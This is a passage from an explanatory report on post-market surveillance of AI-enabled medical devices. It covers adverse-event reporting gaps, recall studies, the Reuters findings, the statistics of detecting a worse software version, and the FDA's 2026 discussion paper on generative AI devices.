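| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing dates matter most for a device that changes. Without the date, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the problem began before or after an update, or even which version the maker was distributing at the time.

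The categories in the database can also be misleading. Only two of the 943 reports were in the "death" category, and in both the device appeared to be unrelated to the death. One "injury" followed a false negative result from heart-scan software, which the maker traced to a human analyst's mistake. The only two reports about a system for remotely monitoring patients' heart signals were classed as malfunctions, but in each an emergency alert had failed to reach the people who needed it, which could kill someone if it happened again.

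Some faults can't be detected from individual reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still have been right, because an 80% estimate leaves a 20% chance of that. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. Similarly, a defibrillator's detector might go from missing one dangerous episode in 500 to missing one in 250. Each miss would look like one the old version could have made, so only counting misses across thousands of episodes would reveal the change.

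Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every three months if they have significantly updated the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. Makers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. This would help investigators match harm to versions of the device, though makers can only report changes they have noticed.

The study excludes devices with premarket approval, which include most pacemakers, defibrillators and brain stimulators. Reports about those devices may be more complete, because specialists follow the patients for years and manufacturers can examine implants that surgeons remove. Even so, St. Jude repeatedly failed to name the cause when it examined defibrillators with battery defects. Faults that show up only across many patients are at least as hard to detect in implants as in other devices.

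### What the recall studies found

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for all 950 AI devices then on the agency's list. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

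Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. The 43% is a share of recalls, and nearly 97% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year. Early recalls are partly a good sign, because someone found the fault quickly. But if new software is riskiest in its first year, a device that gets a new model every year might always be in that period.

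Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead companies to rush launches. Another possible explanation is that publicly traded companies sell more units, so faults have more chances to appear, and employ more people to look for them.

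The study left out software updates that the maker didn't label as recalls, so figures like these might not include a company that found its model getting worse and quietly retrained it under a change control plan.

Few of the devices in this research are implants. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices from the FDA's list, only six of them implanted. Makers had recalled two of the six. With so few devices, the true recall rate for AI implants could plausibly be from about 4% to 78%. The 239 products that combined software with hardware, as implants do, may be a better guide. Makers had recalled 12% of these, compared with 2% of software-only products.

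Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for earlier signs of problems. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found neither a report nor a notice. Searching by device and maker name probably missed some reports and notices, but the result suggests that public reports often give no warning before a recall. The makers may have found many of these faults through their own testing, or through complaints that fell below the reporting threshold.

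### The Reuters investigation

In a February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's list of AI devices. At least 115 of those reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors, the implants whose recordings go through the AccuRhythm filter on the company's servers, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one abnormal rhythm that the device had missed. It said some of the others came from problems with displaying data rather than from the AI. It declined to explain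 fully what had gone wrong in each case.

Medtronic's account is plausible, because a missing episode has several possible causes. The implant might not have flagged it, the filter might have discarded it as a false alarm, or the clinic's screen might not have shown it. Only the company has the records to tell which happened, so outsiders cannot check its account. The 16 reports are also a poor guide to how often the monitors miss an episode, because someone can report a miss only after discovering the abnormal rhythm another way, such as from a hospital recording.

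Reuters also examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It is a rare example of a device sold both before and after its maker added AI, though it isn't an implant. The FDA received eight reports about the device in about three years before the change and at least 100 in about four years afterwards. At least 10 people were reportedly injured in the later period. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

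Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" linking the AI to any injury. The roughly ninefold rise in reports per year is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that risk rose ninefold, because surgeons may have used TruDi much more often after 2021 and the reports don't include the number of operations.

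Samsung Medison gave a similar reply about Sonio Detect, its software for analysing ultrasound scans in pregnancy. A report claimed that the AI was mislabelling parts of the fetus. The company said the report didn't indicate any safety issue and that the FDA had not asked it to do anything.

### How many patients does it take to notice?

Suppose a device causes one serious event per 1,000 patient-years, and an update doubles that rate. The maker knows the old rate and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

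To detect a doubling in the event rate, the maker needs to monitor devices for about 9,000 patient-years, long enough to expect about nine events at the old rate. It could then set the alarm at 15 events. If the rate hasn't changed, chance alone will produce 15 or more events only about 4% of the time. If the rate has doubled, the maker should expect 18 events and will see at least 15 about 79% of the time.

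This assumes that the maker hears about every event. If people report only one in ten, the maker needs ten times as many patient-years, or about 90,000, to collect the same number of reports. One in ten is only an illustration, since the true share is unknown and probably varies a lot between devices.

| Patients using the same version | Time needed if people report every event | Time needed if they report one in ten |
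|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 33 days | 11 months |
| 465,000 (as in Abbott's 2017 pacemaker update) | 7 days | 71 days |

Patients are harmed while the maker waits for enough data. The worse version would cause about nine extra serious events over 9,000 patient-years, and about 90 over 90,000.

Suppose the maker updates the model every month and has 10,000 users. Each version gets about 833 patient-years of use, with less than one serious event expected at the old rate. To keep false alarms below 5%, the maker would have to set the alarm at four events in a month, and a version that doubled the rate would trigger it only about 9% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the new version would have to cause serious events at between six and seven times the old rate. If only one event in ten were reported, it would have to cause them at about 36 times the old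 rate.

To detect a doubling within a single month, the maker would need about 108,000 users, or more than a million if people reported only one event in ten. Few implants have that many users. Even with enough users, a maker that tested 12 versions a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year.

A fault that carries over from one version to the next is easier to find, because the maker can combine several months of data. A maker with 10,000 users would still need about 11 months to find it, and would then have to work out which update introduced it. If every implant learned from its own wearer, the maker could tell from the data only whether the learning procedure was doing more harm on average, not which patients' models had gone wrong.

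These calculations also assume that people's reporting habits stay the same. After a widely read news story, users might report one event in five instead of one in ten, which would double the number of reports even though the device was no more dangerous. A fall in reporting would be worse, because if users got tired of reporting as the device deteriorated, the count might not rise at all.

### Using the device's own data

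A maker can find out sooner whether a device has become less safe by measuring something more common than serious injury. Insulin pumps suit this approach because the glucose sensor keeps recording whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

Under the hypothetical plan for retraining an insulin model, a new version may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the time users spend below 54 mg/dL. The maker could check this by comparing each user's readings before and after the update. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across users, about 400 users would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point rise. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the maker would need about 1,600. Either number is realistic for the first group in a staged release, and a few weeks of readings might be enough.

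The maker would have to allow for other changes over the same weeks, such as a holiday with unusual meals, which it could do by comparing the first group with users still waiting for the update. The monitoring would also rely on the same sensor as the pump, so if the sensor read too high, the data would not show the resulting low glucose.

Monitoring is harder for defibrillators. When one delivers a shock, it stores the heart signal, so a cardiologist can check later whether the shock was necessary. A maker could therefore count unnecessary shocks for each software version fairly reliably. But if the detector fails to recognise a lethal rhythm, the device may not save it as an episode. The patient may die at home, and the maker's servers could show only a lost connection, as they would if the home monitor had been unplugged. To measure missed rhythms, the maker would have to follow up every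 lost connection, or match its patients to death records and recover the implants.

If a retrained detector withheld more shocks, the maker's remote data would soon show fewer unnecessary ones, but any increase in deaths would take much longer to appear. A maker that looked only at its remote data could mistake a more dangerous version for an improvement.

### Who should do the monitoring?

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the topics, which included data sources, monitoring tools and the events that should trigger a reassessment. The FDA received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive, and the commenters mostly disagreed about who should do the work.

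Device makers wanted the FDA to rely on its existing quality rules. The trade group AdvaMed warned that duplicate or overly detailed requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may carry less risk and may not need monitoring after sale, while models that update themselves could need special measures. Its argument about self-updating models is sound, but its argument about locked models overlooks performance drift.

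Hospitals and surgeons supported monitoring but wanted manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association said that some hospitals, especially small rural ones, lack the staff to check AI tools, and that flaws are hard to spot because many models are opaque. It asked the FDA to add AI-specific risks to adverse event reports. It also suggested that detailed monitoring plans from manufacturers could speed up clearance, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

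For implants, the hospitals have a strong case, because one hospital may have only a few patients with a given device, while the maker can have data from every patient who has it. But the maker has a financial reason not to find a problem, so someone outside the company needs enough of the data to check its conclusions.

Patients asked for different measurements and for openness. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that a misfiring device can lead to extra visits, extra tests and distress, which traditional reports rarely record. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted makers to tell patients when they update a model. If a brain stimulator's new settings leave someone slower and more tired, that person may be the first to notice, and they are more likely to connect the change to an update if they know there was one.

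The FDA also needs people to read the reports that makers send. Babic and colleagues suggest quarterly reports for devices that have changed. If makers filed one each quarter for every entry on the FDA's AI list, the agency could receive nearly 6,500 a year. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency had lost many of its AI specialists in the government job cuts of early 2025. About 15 of the 40 people in its main unit for testing medical AI were laid off or chose to leave. Staff in that unit had tried to make devices' models fail and checked whether performance deteriorated over time. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which works on AI policy, lost about a third of its staff of around 30.

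Two former employees said that some reviewers' workload had nearly doubled since the cuts. A spokesman for the health department, which includes the FDA, replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other device and is still recruiting specialists. Both statements can be true, but rigorous standards don't help much if reviewers don't have time to read the data.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

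On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. The FDA asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitored the device more closely after sale. That question also applies to devices that don't use generative AI.

The FDA thinks its usual testing may not work for these products. Reviewers normally expect a maker to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the range may be too large when users can type anything (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency is therefore considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would undergo standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, and the maker would then confirm its performance in a clinical setting. This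 might involve a trial, or only running the device alongside normal care without letting it affect patients.

The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper's examples put advice on adjusting background insulin at the high-risk end, even though a person still has to act on it. By the same logic, a system that changed the dose itself would rank higher.

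After a device is sold, its maker might repeat the standard tests at intervals, ask clinicians to review a sample of real outputs, and watch for performance drift. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also wants to know how makers would detect changes to a model that another company supplies. A device built on an outside model could change without its maker deciding to change it.

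Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, strongly supports accepting more uncertainty. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and it continues for as long as the device is in use. Innolitics would benefit if more companies could afford to enter the market, but it is right about the limits of early studies.

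The exchange could be reasonable for software that drafts a report for a doctor to check, since the doctor can catch many errors before they reach a patient. It is much harder to justify for a closed-loop device. In the example above, a version that doubled the rate of serious events would cause 9 to 90 extra ones before the maker had a good chance of noticing. A trial before sale might not have detected the doubling either, but it would have exposed far fewer people, with doctors watching them closely.

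The proposed methods also have limits for this kind of device. Repeating the original tests would detect a change in the model, but it would detect a change in the patients only if the maker kept adding new data. Reviewing a sample of outputs finds only common errors. If clinicians checked 1,000 randomly chosen insulin doses and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a pump that makes 288 dosing decisions a day would make nearly one wrong decision per user per day.

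The FDA had received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, a report on the responses. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups again wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The discussion paper gives makers the main responsibility for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers.

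Business groups were more concerned about how the FDA would sort devices by risk. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for clear criteria and worked examples, so that a small difference in how a maker describes a device doesn't lead to a large difference in what the maker has to prove. It also argued that a tool isn't necessarily riskier because patients use it directly, and that the test should be whether adequate safeguards apply before the output influences treatment. That test would count against a closed-loop implant, which acts before anyone can review its decision.

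People outside the industry whom MedTech Dive interviewed in September favoured more monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, said that current monitoring standards are too loose. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but said that in her experience they don't always do so. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, wanted the FDA to oversee chatbots too, including those that companies don't market for health.

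It is unclear whether the FDA can enforce such an exchange. The agency says the paper doesn't address whether its current legal authority is sufficient. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the proposals for testing before sale seem to fit existing processes, but that the controls after sale may need new powers. A maker that has already received authorisation has less reason to finish an expensive monitoring programme. If the FDA could neither compel it to continue nor suspend sales if it stopped, patients would have accepted the extra uncertainty and got little in return.

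Lenz also points out that the FDA's existing guidance lets data collected after sale settle some questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use such data this way. If it became more willing to do so for generative AI, it might do the same for other types of device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on changing AI devices took more than five years to lead to final guidance on change control plans.
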